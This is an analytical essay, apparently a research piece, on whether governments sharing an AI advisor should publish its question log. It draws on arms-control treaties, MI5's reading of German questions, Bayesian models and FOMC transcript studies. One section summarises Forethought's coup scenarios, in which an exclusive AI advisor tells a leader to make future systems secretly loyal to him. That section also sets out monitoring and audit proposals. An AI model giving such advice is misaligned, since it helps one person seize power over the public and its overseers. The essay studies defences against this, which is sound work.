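He also saw a benefit in offering openness to governments that might refuse it. In 1948 he urged the US Secretary of State to propose full mutual openness. A government that refused, he argued, would in effect admit that it lacked confidence in its own cause. By the same logic, if B and C proposed an open record and A vetoed it, the veto would suggest that A lacked confidence in its own cause.

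In a 1964 essay quoted by the blogger johnw, Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, recalled that Bohr thought people needed privacy to make mistakes and correct them. In Oppenheimer's account, Bohr thought only what might threaten the world's security had to be made public. On that principle, A would have to disclose its blockade question, but C could keep its reserve price private.

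Governments never adopted Bohr's plan, so nobody knows whether it would have prevented the arms race. The nearest test came between 1986 and 1989, when a series of Soviet initiatives opened the country's nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to international scrutiny. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits these initiatives with helping to end the nuclear arms race. Soviet politics was changing in many other ways then, so it is hard to say how much openness contributed.

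### When only one leader has the advisor

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies a similar worry to AI advice. The danger comes when a head of state or a company executive alone has AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, cyber offence and weapons design. Such a leader could ask it how to get the armed forces to adopt AI systems that obey one person, and then whether those systems were loyal enough to support a coup. If everyone had such AI, rival groups could keep each other in check.

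In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a national AI project fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. He consults an advisor that nobody else can use, and it tells him to make all future systems secretly loyal to him. He later uses military robots to surround the White House.

Davidson and colleagues recommend making AI for strategy and general intellectual work public wherever possible. Where that is too risky, trusted outsiders, such as auditors, legislators from several parties and officials of friendly governments, should get the same access as the head of state. If the developer withholds a capability even from them, they should at least be able to monitor its use, and several of them should receive the logs and transcripts. Because some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, reviewers should look for patterns and compare them with each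 user's official duties. The AI should alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup.

These proposals are closer to a log checked by several auditors than to an open record. Forethought advises against sharing military capabilities widely. Joint ownership also removes part of the problem, because B and C can ask the AI the same question as A if they think of it.

Forethought is also mainly concerned about leaders who turn on their own country. If A's president used the advisor to plan a coup at home, the governments of B and C would learn of it from an open record. A's delegate probably answers to the president, so A's parliament and courts would learn of the plan only if they had their own access to the record. An open record among governments therefore protects them from one another better than it protects citizens from their own leaders.

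### How likely does detection have to be?

An open record could deter a member from seeking secret advantage because the other members would be more likely to notice the attempt. The member would also gain less from succeeding, since its rivals would have the same answer.

The effect of detection is easy to work out with numbers. Let G be A's gain if nobody notices, L the penalty if somebody does, and d the chance that somebody does. A refrains when the penalty it expects is larger than the gain it expects:

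dL > (1 − d)G

The chance of detection, d, must therefore exceed G/(G + L), where G is the gain and L is the penalty. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 5, d must exceed 10/15, or two thirds.

Suppose that B and C read the answer as soon as A does and take precautions, so that A's gain falls from 10 to 2. The chance of detection needed to deter A then falls to 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Sharing the answer can therefore make up for poor detection. The units in the table are arbitrary, since only the ratio of gain to penalty affects the result.

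| Gain if nobody notices | Penalty if caught | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | above 67% |
| 5 | 5 | above 50% |
| 2 | 5 | above 29% |
| 10 | 20 | above 33% |
| 10 | 1 | above 91% |

The last row matters because governments don't always punish the violations they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If B and C valued the advisor too much to risk a quarrel with A, they might fail to deter A even if they could read everything it wrote.

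An open record would not make detection certain either. B and C could read every question, but they would have to pick out the important ones from thousands a day, and they often couldn't tell from a question what the asker intended. A could also split its blockade question into twenty smaller ones about shipping routes, insurance and fuel stocks.

The formula also assumes that A loses the whole gain when it is caught. That is roughly right for a blockade, because a rival that knows the plan can prepare for it. But A keeps whatever it has learned from an answer, even after it is caught. Suppose A asked for a design that would keep half its value once the others found out. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 5, A would break even if caught and gain 10 if not, so it would go ahead unless it was certain to be caught. In such cases, the members would do better to have the advisor refuse than to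 rely on the record.

### Three ways of sharing military information

Arms control treaties have tried sharing information with all members, with one other party, and with the public.

The Open Skies Treaty is the closest of these to an open record. Since 2002, its members have been able to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory and photograph it. The Congressional Research Service (2019), which advises the US Congress, counted 34 members and 1,500 flights by October 2019. Representatives of the observing and observed states could travel on the same flight.

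Under the treaty, whose text the Government of Canada has put online, the crew may not transmit any data during the flight, and the film goes into a sealed container in front of both states. The observed state has a right to a copy. Any other member can request one from the observing state, but it must notify the observed state and may use the images only for the treaty's purposes. A joint advisor could adopt the notification rule, so that B would know whenever A opened its grid survey.

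Other rules limit what the flights expose. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, the images can show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, coarser than the best commercial satellite pictures. The observing state must give at least 72 hours' notice, but the host may ask for a different route only for safety reasons. Members still disputed the limits. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that from 2010 Russia barred flights near its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, on legal grounds that the United States and other members rejected.

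The two largest members have since left. TRT World's *US says it's pulling out of Open Skies surveillance treaty* reports that when the United States announced its withdrawal in May 2020, it accused Russia of violations and argued that satellites could get the same images quickly and at less cost. Russia followed in December 2021. According to The Fulcrum, an American news site, Moscow's reason was that the remaining members could not guarantee they would keep their pictures of Russia from the United States. The other 32 members pledged to carry on, though SIPRI points out that they can no longer fly over Russia or the United States. The flights continue on a smaller scale. Bosnian broadcaster RTV SLON's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026) announced a Romanian-led flight over Bosnia and Herzegovina for September 2026.

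Russia's complaint would also apply to an advisor. If A left, its ally C could still show it B's questions, but B would no longer see A's. The founders could forbid members to share the record with outsiders, but the ban would be hard to enforce.

Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two governments privately exchanged detailed data on their missiles, bombers and launchers twice a year, and each could inspect the other's bases at short notice. The public saw mainly totals. This was enough for two parties that mostly feared each other, and neither had to show its bases to the rest of the world. The governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA. But Russia suspended its part in the exchange in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts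 and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes, and the extension ran out in February 2026.

Since the early 1990s, the UN has invited governments to report each year to its public Register of Conventional Arms on the tanks, warships, combat aircraft and other major weapons they import and export. Reporting is voluntary, and no inspectors check the figures. More than a hundred governments a year took part in the early 2000s, but far fewer have done so since. A government that stops reporting faces almost no penalty, so the formula would predict this decline.

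An advisor has an advantage over all three arrangements because it could record each question automatically, without relying on a government to report it. Russia could withhold its missile data, but member A could keep its questions off an open record only by asking them elsewhere.

None of this history directly shows that sharing information deters anyone. The 1,500 flights show that governments will accept extensive mutual observation, but nobody can count the secret build-ups they abandoned because of it.

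### When the evidence is also a target

Governments rarely agree to openness, even though it could deter cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security, since an inspector who can tell whether a base holds forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The monitoring state offers better terms in return for restraint. The other state can accept these terms and still try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, and the better terms end in that case too. S stands for the value that both states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward. G is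 now the amount by which successful arming beats being caught. Leaving out a discount for later payoffs, the state keeps to the deal when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a member risks losing, and the right side is what it can expect from cheating. With a reward of 20, a gain of 50, a cost of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of success, the condition holds if τ is at least 11 per cent. If the chance of success doubles, the minimum rises to 31 per cent, and if the cost is also zero, it rises to about 38 per cent.

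An advisor could worsen both quantities. Good advice would help a member succeed sooner, and asking for it would take almost no resources. So members might need to watch one another more closely than states that limit missiles do.

In the model, a state can always allow enough monitoring to meet this condition, however large the temptation to cheat. The two states would therefore always reach a deal if monitoring revealed nothing else. But it usually reveals more, and above a certain level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the deal. If the minimum level of openness is 31 per cent and the maximum is 60 per cent, any level in between will do, but if the maximum is only 25 per cent, no agreement is possible.

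Coe and Vaynman test the model on several historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could spot a battleship during the years it took to build. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where inspectors would have had to distinguish military from civilian equipment. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had. It worried about its partner France as well as its enemies, since France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

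Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq undermines Bohr's claim about refusals. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his survival. The inspectors needed to enter the palaces where he lived and question staff from the office that concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact plotters. American officials took his refusal as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If B vetoed an open record to protect its grid, A and C could likewise misread the veto as a sign that B was hiding something.

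The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories, so negotiators settled on narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength.

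The trade-off is unlikely to explain every failure. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can help bring about agreements and affect how strictly states verify them. The historical cases also concern whether states could reach an agreement, not whether they cheated after signing one. But the trade-off seems a serious problem for an open record, because the same text would often contain both evidence of misuse and secrets worth protecting.

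How serious the trade-off is depends on the question. Publishing A's vaccine design exposes nothing that B or C could attack. Publishing A's blockade question exposes a plan, but the record is meant to spoil plans of that kind. The trade-off is severe for B's survey of its own grid, because the record reveals more than the other members need to know, which is only that the grid was B's and not A's. Something like the missile sensor would suit this case much better, because it would confirm whose grid the question concerned and reveal nothing more.

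Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could do such checks if both sides trust it to report violations and keep out spies. The UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to keep out spies. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long inspected states while keeping their records confidential.

### The same answer in unequal hands

The calculation in which A's gain fell from 10 to 2 was based on the assumption that B and C could use A's answer, but they may not be able to. If A has a large navy and C has none, reading how to mount a blockade doesn't enable C to mount one. Forethought raises the related problem that people with access to the same AI model may still be unequal if one of them controls most of the computing power needed to get the best results from it. A could use the advisor's answer as the starting point for a million further calculations on its own machines, while C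 could run only a few.

Equal access still helps weaker members when they lack information. *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, from the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's meetings, describes the flights as a way to inform all participants "regardless of size". The Moscow Times (2021) cites two researchers in Hamburg who warned that the American withdrawal would hurt European allies because most of them had no reconnaissance satellites. The United States could give up the shared images because it had better ones. Similarly, even without a navy, C would value a warning about A's blockade because it could stockpile fuel, reroute its ships or ask for help. The warning would reduce A's gain from the blockade, even though it gave C no new means of attack.

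The case for equal access is weaker when the question comes from C. Suppose C asks how to defend its main port, and the answer is worth 2 to C if no other member sees it. If the answer is published, A may learn where the defences are thin, which could be worth 6 to A because it has a navy. Publication would turn C's advantage of 2 into a disadvantage of 4. Over many such questions, the strongest member could gain the most from an open record because it can exploit more of what the others reveal.

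The founders could reduce part of this inequality by giving every member the same computing allowance for follow-up questions, though A could still do more work on its own machines. They have no comparable way to equalise navies. C therefore has conflicting interests, because it would benefit most from seeing A's questions but could also lose the most by revealing its own.

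## What do a member's questions reveal about its intentions?

C would want to see A's questions even if the answers stayed confidential, because a member's choice of questions can reveal its plans. If A asked about blockades, C would learn that A had begun to study them, even if the advisor's answer contained nothing beyond what is in a naval textbook. British intelligence officers read German questions to infer German plans during the Second World War.

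### What Germany asked its spies

From 1940, the British security service, MI5, caught or recruited most of the spies Germany sent to Britain, and had many of them keep reporting to their German employers. Masterman, an Oxford historian who helped run the operation, describes it in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), which he wrote for MI5 in 1945. A committee approved every report before an agent sent it, so Germany received only false information and true facts that Britain could spare. But the German officers had to send questions to get these reports, and their questions were genuine.

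Masterman reasoned that a government planning to land in the south-west of England wouldn't keep asking about defences in the south-east. If it stopped asking about beaches, it had probably given up the landing. By the autumn of 1942, German officers had asked about 354 factories and firms and some 288 airfields and other air force sites, so MI5 could look for changes across a large collection of questions.

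German officers' questions about food were especially revealing. In the autumn of 1940, they asked where Britain kept its stores, which, together with their questions about coastal defences, suggested that Germany planned to invade. In the spring of 1941 they asked about the size of civilian rations, and that summer about prices and shipments from the Americas. MI5 concluded from these later questions that Germany now hoped to wear Britain down by blockade, and it could do so however harmless the replies were.

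That autumn the evidence became harder to interpret, because the Germans asked about both prices and the location of food stores. An invading army would need to find food, so the questions about stores could have meant a new plan to invade in 1942. Masterman and his colleagues decided that a tighter blockade was more likely. The questions also tended to support existing judgements. In August 1941, the officers studying them told the army that Germany seemed to have dropped its invasion plans for the year, but the army had already reached that view from other evidence.

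Masterman gives an example of a warning that nobody used. In August 1941, Germany sent a double agent code-named Tricycle to the United States with a long list of questions, about a third of which concerned Hawaii. In the rest of the list, the Germans mostly wanted general figures, such as how many bombers American factories built each month, but for Pearl Harbor they wanted sketches of the wharf, workshops, fuel tanks and dry docks. British intelligence and the FBI both had the list by late August, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

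Masterman thinks the list of questions clearly showed that Pearl Harbor would be the first target if the United States entered the war. But he was writing four years after the attack. In August 1941, a reader also had to consider the other two-thirds of the list, which covered subjects such as tanks, American public finances and the training of Canadian pilots. The British passed the list around without pressing its importance on the Americans. Masterman concedes that German intentions were easier to see in retrospect and that Britain could have made better use of the questions. His examples show that the clues were there, but not how often someone would have picked out the right ones in time.

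MI5 also had an easier task than B and C would have. Germany was already at war with Britain, so MI5 knew the questions served a hostile purpose and only had to work out which one. B and C would first have to decide whether A was planning anything at all.

### How much can one question prove?

Suppose 5 per cent of members are planning a blockade. Sixty per cent of these planners ask the advisor about shipping insurance, because they want to know how soon insurers would stop covering voyages to the blockaded ports. Five per cent of the other members ask the same thing for ordinary commercial reasons.

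Out of 2,000 such members, 100 would be planners, and 60 of them would ask. Another 95 of the 1,900 peaceful members would ask too. So 60 of the 155 members who asked would be planning a blockade, or about 39 per cent. In general, if p is the share of members who are planning a blockade, a is the share of planners who ask, and b is the share of others who ask, then the chance that a member who asks is a planner is

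pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

One harmless-looking question has raised the probability that the member is guilty from 5 to 39 per cent, but it is still more likely to be innocent. Whether C should act depends on the cost of acting. If stockpiling fuel costs C 1 and would save it 5 in a blockade, stockpiling makes sense whenever the probability is above 20 per cent. Sending warships would cost far more and might start the conflict C fears, so C would want much stronger evidence before sending them.

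Now suppose that 30 per cent of the peaceful members ask about shipping insurance. That makes 570 innocent questions alongside the same 60 from planners. The probability that a question came from a planner falls to 60/630, or just under 10 per cent, so C would no longer stockpile. Members could deliberately produce this effect by asking decoy questions to make the log harder to read.

Decoys work only if members also ask them when they have nothing to hide. If A asks decoys only while it is planning a blockade, they become a sign of planning too. A could ask about ten straits to hide which one it meant to close, but C would still see that A was thinking about closing a strait. To make the insurance question worthless as evidence, A would have to ask it every month, whatever its plans, and might use up part of its allowance on answers it didn't want. Cryptography may offer a less wasteful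 way to hide a question.

Decoys are also less effective against a reader who combines several questions. Suppose A also asks about fuel stocks, and this second question is as telling as the first and independent of it. The probability then rises from 39 to 88 per cent without decoys, and from just under 10 to 17 per cent with decoys for both questions. Even with decoys, each further question would raise it again. In practice the questions might not be independent, since a government with an innocent interest in shipping could easily want to know about both fuel and insurance. Counting them as separate evidence would then exaggerate the danger.

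All these figures are invented. B and C would have to guess the real ones, and their guesses would partly reflect how much they already distrusted A. If B's initial suspicion is 1 per cent and C's is 20 per cent, the same insurance question raises them to 11 per cent and 75 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same log entry, but their estimates are now further apart than before they read it. An open record meant to reassure everyone could leave two allies arguing over whether to prepare for war.

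A could exploit this by asking questions that it wanted the others to read. German officers didn't know that MI5 was reading their questions, but every member would know that the record was open. A might ask about a northern strait while planning to close a southern one, or ask about a blockade it didn't intend to mount in order to frighten a rival into concessions. Masterman's agents sometimes influenced the questions that the Germans asked. An agent under pressure to describe troops in East Anglia could mention rumours of movements in Scotland and offer to go there, and the Germans would usually agree. Similarly, A could spread a rumour that made C ask about the wrong port, and then treat C's question as a sign of what C believed.

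### When the questions stop

In late 1944, Masterman noticed that German officers had stopped asking about gas warfare. He concluded that Germany had abandoned any idea of using gas and no longer expected Britain to use it. Two years earlier, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov had drawn the opposite lesson from a silence.

In 1940, Flerov and his pupil Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without anything hitting them. Soviet nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded the following year, and Flerov failed to persuade colleagues or officials to restart it. He then noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to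 urge a Soviet one.

The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books repeats a similar recollection from Igor Golovin, who supported the work of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project. Golovin said that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. The remark is third-hand, because the blog took it from a book by Herbert York, but it agrees with the account of Flerov's reasoning.

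The silence convinced Flerov, but it probably had less effect on Soviet policy. According to the same review, his letter would probably not have been enough by itself; Soviet spies had also obtained a secret British report that an atomic bomb was feasible. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says the report reached Moscow in October 1941 and nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because his British spies' information seemed too good. Stalin ordered work on a uranium bomb only in September 1942, after further intelligence about German research. If Beria could dismiss a genuine secret document as a plant, C could certainly dismiss a question that A knew would be public.

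The two silences had opposite meanings. The Germans fell silent because they no longer needed information about gas, and the Americans because they had findings to protect. If A stopped asking about shipping, C would have to weigh both of these explanations and several others. A might have dropped its plan, learned enough to carry it out, become wary of having its questions read, or taken them to a private system.

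Flerov could also tell that the silence was unusual, because nuclear physicists had been publishing regularly. A member's silence toward an advisor would likewise be informative only if that member usually asked questions. The table applies the same formula to questions and silence, and all its figures are invented.

| Members planning a blockade | Planners who ask | Others who ask | Chance of a plan if a member asks | Chance of a plan if it doesn't |
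|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 39% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 5% | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 95% | 3% | 34% |

The last row describes a question that nearly every peaceful member routinely asks, such as what freight rates will be next month. Half of the planners stop asking it because they don't want to draw attention to their interest in shipping. C should therefore worry if A stops asking, and A could avoid suspicion by continuing to ask.

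### Why removing names might not help

The members could agree to publish the questions without saying who asked them. This would hide little in a group of three, and even in a larger group a member's habits could identify it.

Masterman found that Germany's intelligence stations had habits of this kind. Oslo asked about the weather, but only in the north, and showed little interest in military matters. Brest was especially concerned with sabotage. Hamburg usually gave its agents a particular area to cover and asked mainly about the air force, while Berlin asked about politics and organisation. Agents of the same station received recognisably similar questions. Someone who knew these patterns could probably have guessed which station had written an unsigned questionnaire.

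Investors are just as consistent. American companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which puts them online in a system called EDGAR. Its server logs every request for a page. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *IQ from IP*, used these logs from 2004 to 2015 to study how large investment firms follow company insiders, such as top executives, who must report trades in their own company's shares. The researchers matched internet addresses in the logs to individual investment firms. An earlier version of *IQ from IP* says no previous study had traced searches to particular institutional investors.

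A firm that had downloaded an insider's report from a company in one quarter was over 41 percentage points more likely to download one from the same company in the next. After adjusting for risk, the shares that firms bought in companies they had been following in this way beat their other purchases by more than 12 per cent a year.

Every document in this study was public, so rivals could read anything the investors read on EDGAR. But a rival that saw the log would also know which companies a successful investor was watching, and could tell which of its purchases to take most seriously. An open record could expose members in the same way, even if the advisor answered only from published sources.

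The 12 per cent figure covers only purchases that firms did make, so a rival can't use it to estimate how likely a download is to lead to a purchase. The researchers also had more than a decade of data on many firms and thousands of companies. Governments plan blockades so rarely that B and C would never have a comparable record of what governments ask beforehand. The evidence applies better to C's bond sales. If C asked about demand for its bonds two weeks before every auction, bidders would soon learn the pattern, and they would infer from the same question at an unusual time that C was preparing an unannounced sale. Leaving C's name off the question wouldn't help much, since few other members would want to know about demand for C's bonds.

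### Questions that expose the asker's weak points

German officers' questions also revealed what they didn't know. Between March and July 1942, they tried at least five times to find out about a "crusher" tank that did not exist. They asked about an underground aircraft factory with nearly eight thousand workers, but didn't know where it was. MI5 also had a German handbook on the British army. By comparing it with the questions, MI5 could see where the Germans were unsure and would be easiest to deceive.

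Other questions showed what Germany feared. In 1944, it sent an agent code-named Zigzag to Britain to find out about, among other things, a new British radio frequency that the Germans believed might interfere with their V-2 rocket. Zigzag was working for the British, so they learned which part of the rocket programme worried the Germans.

The British made the most use of this kind of exposure after flying bombs began to hit London in June 1944. Germany asked its agents where the bombs had landed, and British officers realised that Germany would have to rely mainly on these reports to correct its aim. Most bombs were falling two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. The double agents exaggerated the number landing further north and west, so that the Germans would think they were overshooting and shorten the range. When V-2 rockets followed, the agents reported real hits in central London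 but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. Over four weeks in early 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week. Masterman credits the deception with helping to save many thousands of lives, though he helped carry it out.

A could exploit B in the same way without seeing or altering the advisor's answers, as long as it could see B's questions. If B asked how to keep its grid stable when one control centre's readings are wrong, A would learn which readings to tamper with. Even a question about how long it takes to replace a certain transformer would suggest that B has no spare. A broad request for a survey of B's grid would reveal much less, but B would have to follow it with narrower questions to get useful advice.

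Questions about defence can also look like preparations for an attack. In December 1944, German officers asked how ready two American airborne divisions in France were for combat. Masterman says that Germany was entirely on the defensive then, and a defender would have good reason to ask. Very soon afterwards, Germany launched a major offensive in the Ardennes, and Masterman takes the question as a sign of it. Someone who read the question before the offensive could reasonably have concluded that Germany was preparing either to defend or to attack.

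The insurance question is ambiguous in the same way. A asks it because it wants to impose a blockade, but C might ask it because it expects to suffer one. As tension rises, more peaceful members will worry about their shipping and ask, which unintentionally makes it harder to tell who is planning a blockade. If the share of members planning a blockade rises from 5 to 20 per cent in a crisis, while the share of peaceful members who ask rises from 5 to 30 per cent, a member who asks has a 33 per cent chance of planning one. That is lower than the 39 per cent in calmer times, even though four times as many members are planning a blockade.

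Knowing whose territory a question concerns would settle some of these cases. A question about the weak points of someone else's grid is a much better warning of hostile intent than one about the asker's own, and the other members have a stronger claim to see it. But publishing every question while withholding the answers would only partly protect B, because A could learn a good deal about where B's grid was weak from the order and detail of B's follow-up questions.

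## How do people speak when the record will be published?

If B's officials know that other governments will read their follow-up questions, they may phrase more cautiously, or decide not to ask, the ones that would expose the weak points of B's grid. Some of the best evidence on how experts react to a published record comes from the committee that sets interest rates in the United States. Its members learned in 1993 that the public would be able to read discussions they had thought were private.

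### The transcripts in the archive

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has 19 members: the seven governors of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. It usually meets eight times a year. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that no word-for-word record survived once the staff erased the tapes, but the staff typed out nearly every word before reusing them and kept a copy.

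Most members found this out in October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting. It formally adopted the same rule for new transcripts in February 1995, though members had largely assumed it would since late 1993.

Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, had argued against publication. He told Congress that members tested new ideas on one another and rejected many of them. They could not do this, he said, if they worried that half-formed thoughts would soon be public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He also predicted that members would settle their positions in private talks before the meeting.

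The discovery gave researchers two sets of transcripts from largely the same people, who thought they were speaking privately in the first and expected publication in the second. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used these transcripts to look for two opposing effects. Members who want to seem competent might prepare more thoroughly once outsiders can check their work (the discipline effect). They might also avoid saying anything that sets them apart from their colleagues, in case they turn out to be wrong (the conformity effect).

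The study covers 1989 to 1997, about four years on either side of the change, and follows the 19 members who were serving when it happened. It treats the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members take turns presenting views of the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy and the others respond, so they have to improvise more. The table shows how an average member's contribution changed.

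| Change after 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
| Separate statements | −10% | −16% |
| Questions | −3% | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |

All four changes in the policy discussion are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but in the discussion of the economy only the increase in numbers is significant. Members seem to have replaced some of the back-and-forth over policy with longer speeches, many of them probably written beforehand.

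The fall in questions is the most worrying of these results for a joint advisor, because members can use an advisor only by asking it things. But FOMC members were debating with colleagues and staff, and could make a point in a speech instead of a question. A speech won't get an official an answer from an advisor, so questions to an advisor might fall less.

### Newcomers and veterans

Comparing the years before and after 1993 can't show that publication caused these changes. The economy was different, and several economists with academic backgrounds joined the committee. Hansen and colleagues limit the problem of new members by following only those who were already there. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993. If its editors deleted short interruptions, members would appear to have made fewer statements even if they talked exactly as before.

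Hansen and colleagues therefore compare newcomers with veterans. Someone who has worked at the Fed for 20 years has a reputation that one more meeting will hardly alter, while a newcomer still has to establish one. If concern for reputation drives the reaction to publication, newcomers should react more. For each measure of speech, such as the number of questions, the study estimates

speech = member's usual level + level at that meeting + η × experience + φ × experience × T

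where T is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on, and experience is the number of years the member has worked at the Fed. The first term removes lasting differences between people, such as a talkative nature. The second removes anything that affected everyone at a meeting equally, including a recession or a change in editing. The coefficient η allows people to change their way of speaking as they gain experience, whatever the publication rule. What remains is φ, which shows whether the effect of experience changed once members expected publication.

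The study compares two members whose experience differs by 20 years. In the policy discussion, the newcomer's questions fell by more than the veteran's, and the difference was 52 per cent of the average before 1993. For statements, the difference was 34 per cent. Newcomers also kept to fewer topics and seemed slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan's proposal. They did not speak significantly fewer words than veterans, so they apparently gave their views in a few long statements and then stayed out of the argument.

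In the discussion of the economy, by contrast, newcomers increased their use of numbers by an extra 48 per cent and raised topics that their colleagues did not. This suggests that they prepared more for the part of the meeting where preparation was most useful.

As a check, the researchers pretended that the rule had changed in October 1990 and ran the same tests on the years before the real change. Newcomers and veterans differed significantly only in the number of words they spoke about policy, which was not among the effects found after 1993. The differences found after 1993 therefore probably didn't continue an older trend.

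The evidence on disagreement is weaker than the evidence on questions. Another researcher, Ellen Meade, had read the transcripts and marked every objection members voiced to the chairman's proposal. Hansen and colleagues used her list to work out which topics tended to accompany an objection, and estimated from each member's topics how likely that member was to object. By this estimate, newcomers became less likely to object. But when they used Meade's marks directly, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

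Another limit of the comparison is that it can detect only the part of the reaction to publication that varies with experience. If publication had made every member equally guarded, the term for each meeting would have absorbed the whole effect and φ would have been zero. The simple before-and-after figures include the reaction shared by all members, but mixed with the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

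### Did better preparation make up for conformity?

Hansen and colleagues judge that it did, at least among newcomers. They argue that if someone's remarks contain useful information, other people will take up the same subjects. They therefore measured how closely each member's topics in the discussion of the economy matched what every other member then talked about in the policy discussion. They combined these matches using a method similar to the one Google developed to rank web pages. A member scored highly if influential colleagues took up the same topics. They also calculated influence from one meeting to the next.

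After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, by 2 to 7 per cent within a meeting and 1 to 6 per cent across meetings, depending on how the study measures similarity. Their influence on Greenspan across meetings rose by 2 to 12 per cent. Influence on him mattered because he dominated the committee, and members rarely if ever got a policy adopted that he opposed.

These results suggest that newcomers had more to contribute even though they asked fewer questions. But the measure can't fully distinguish leading a discussion from anticipating it. A newcomer who correctly guessed what Greenspan would want to discuss next month, and raised it early to look well informed, would also score highly. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that influence doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

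A separate study, *The effect of "sunshine" on policy deliberation*, gives some reason to doubt that the debate became less thoughtful. It measures how often members supported their views with reasoned arguments, and finds that releasing the transcripts had no effect once other influences were controlled for. Members gave more reasons when they disagreed more often and took part more equally, and the committee's leaders also had a strong effect. This is consistent with the fall in questions, because a prepared speech can be full of reasons. But it suggests that Greenspan's prediction of a sterile record was too pessimistic.

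Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, was on the staff when the Fed first considered what to do with its meeting transcripts. He says in Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026) that publication impeded discussion to some extent, but that members also prepared more because they relied more on written statements.

### Disagreement outside the meeting

Members may have stopped disagreeing on the record because they had already settled their differences elsewhere. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) explains why experts might do this.

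Their model has three experts who must decide whether to change an interest rate. Each forms a private opinion. Competent experts always judge the economy correctly, while the others do no better than chance, and none of them knows whether they are competent. The public never finds out whether the decision was right, so it judges the experts by whether they agree. Agreement is a sign of competence because competent experts always agree with one another.

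Suppose half of all experts are competent. If the public sees three of them agree, it should raise its estimate of the chance that each is competent from 50 to 64 per cent. If two agree and the third does not, the estimate stays at 50 per cent for the two but falls to 17 per cent for the third. An expert who expects to be outnumbered therefore has a strong reason to find out the others' opinions before the public meeting and to keep quiet during it.

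If all three meet privately beforehand, the public record shows only the position they agreed on, and the public learns no more than it would from a closed meeting. If only some of them meet, the record reveals a little more about who thinks what, but those who met may commit to a position before hearing from the others. Swank and colleagues conclude that the resulting decisions are usually worse than those of a closed meeting.

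Closed meetings don't solve the problem either, because publishing a decision while keeping the discussion secret can encourage experts to choose whichever option makes them look united. Suppose the experts should change the rate only if all three favour it. If they change it, the public concludes that they agreed and puts each expert's chance of being competent at 64 per cent. If they leave it alone, the public thinks they may have disagreed and lowers that estimate to 46 per cent. Experts who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes change the rate when only two of them think it wise.

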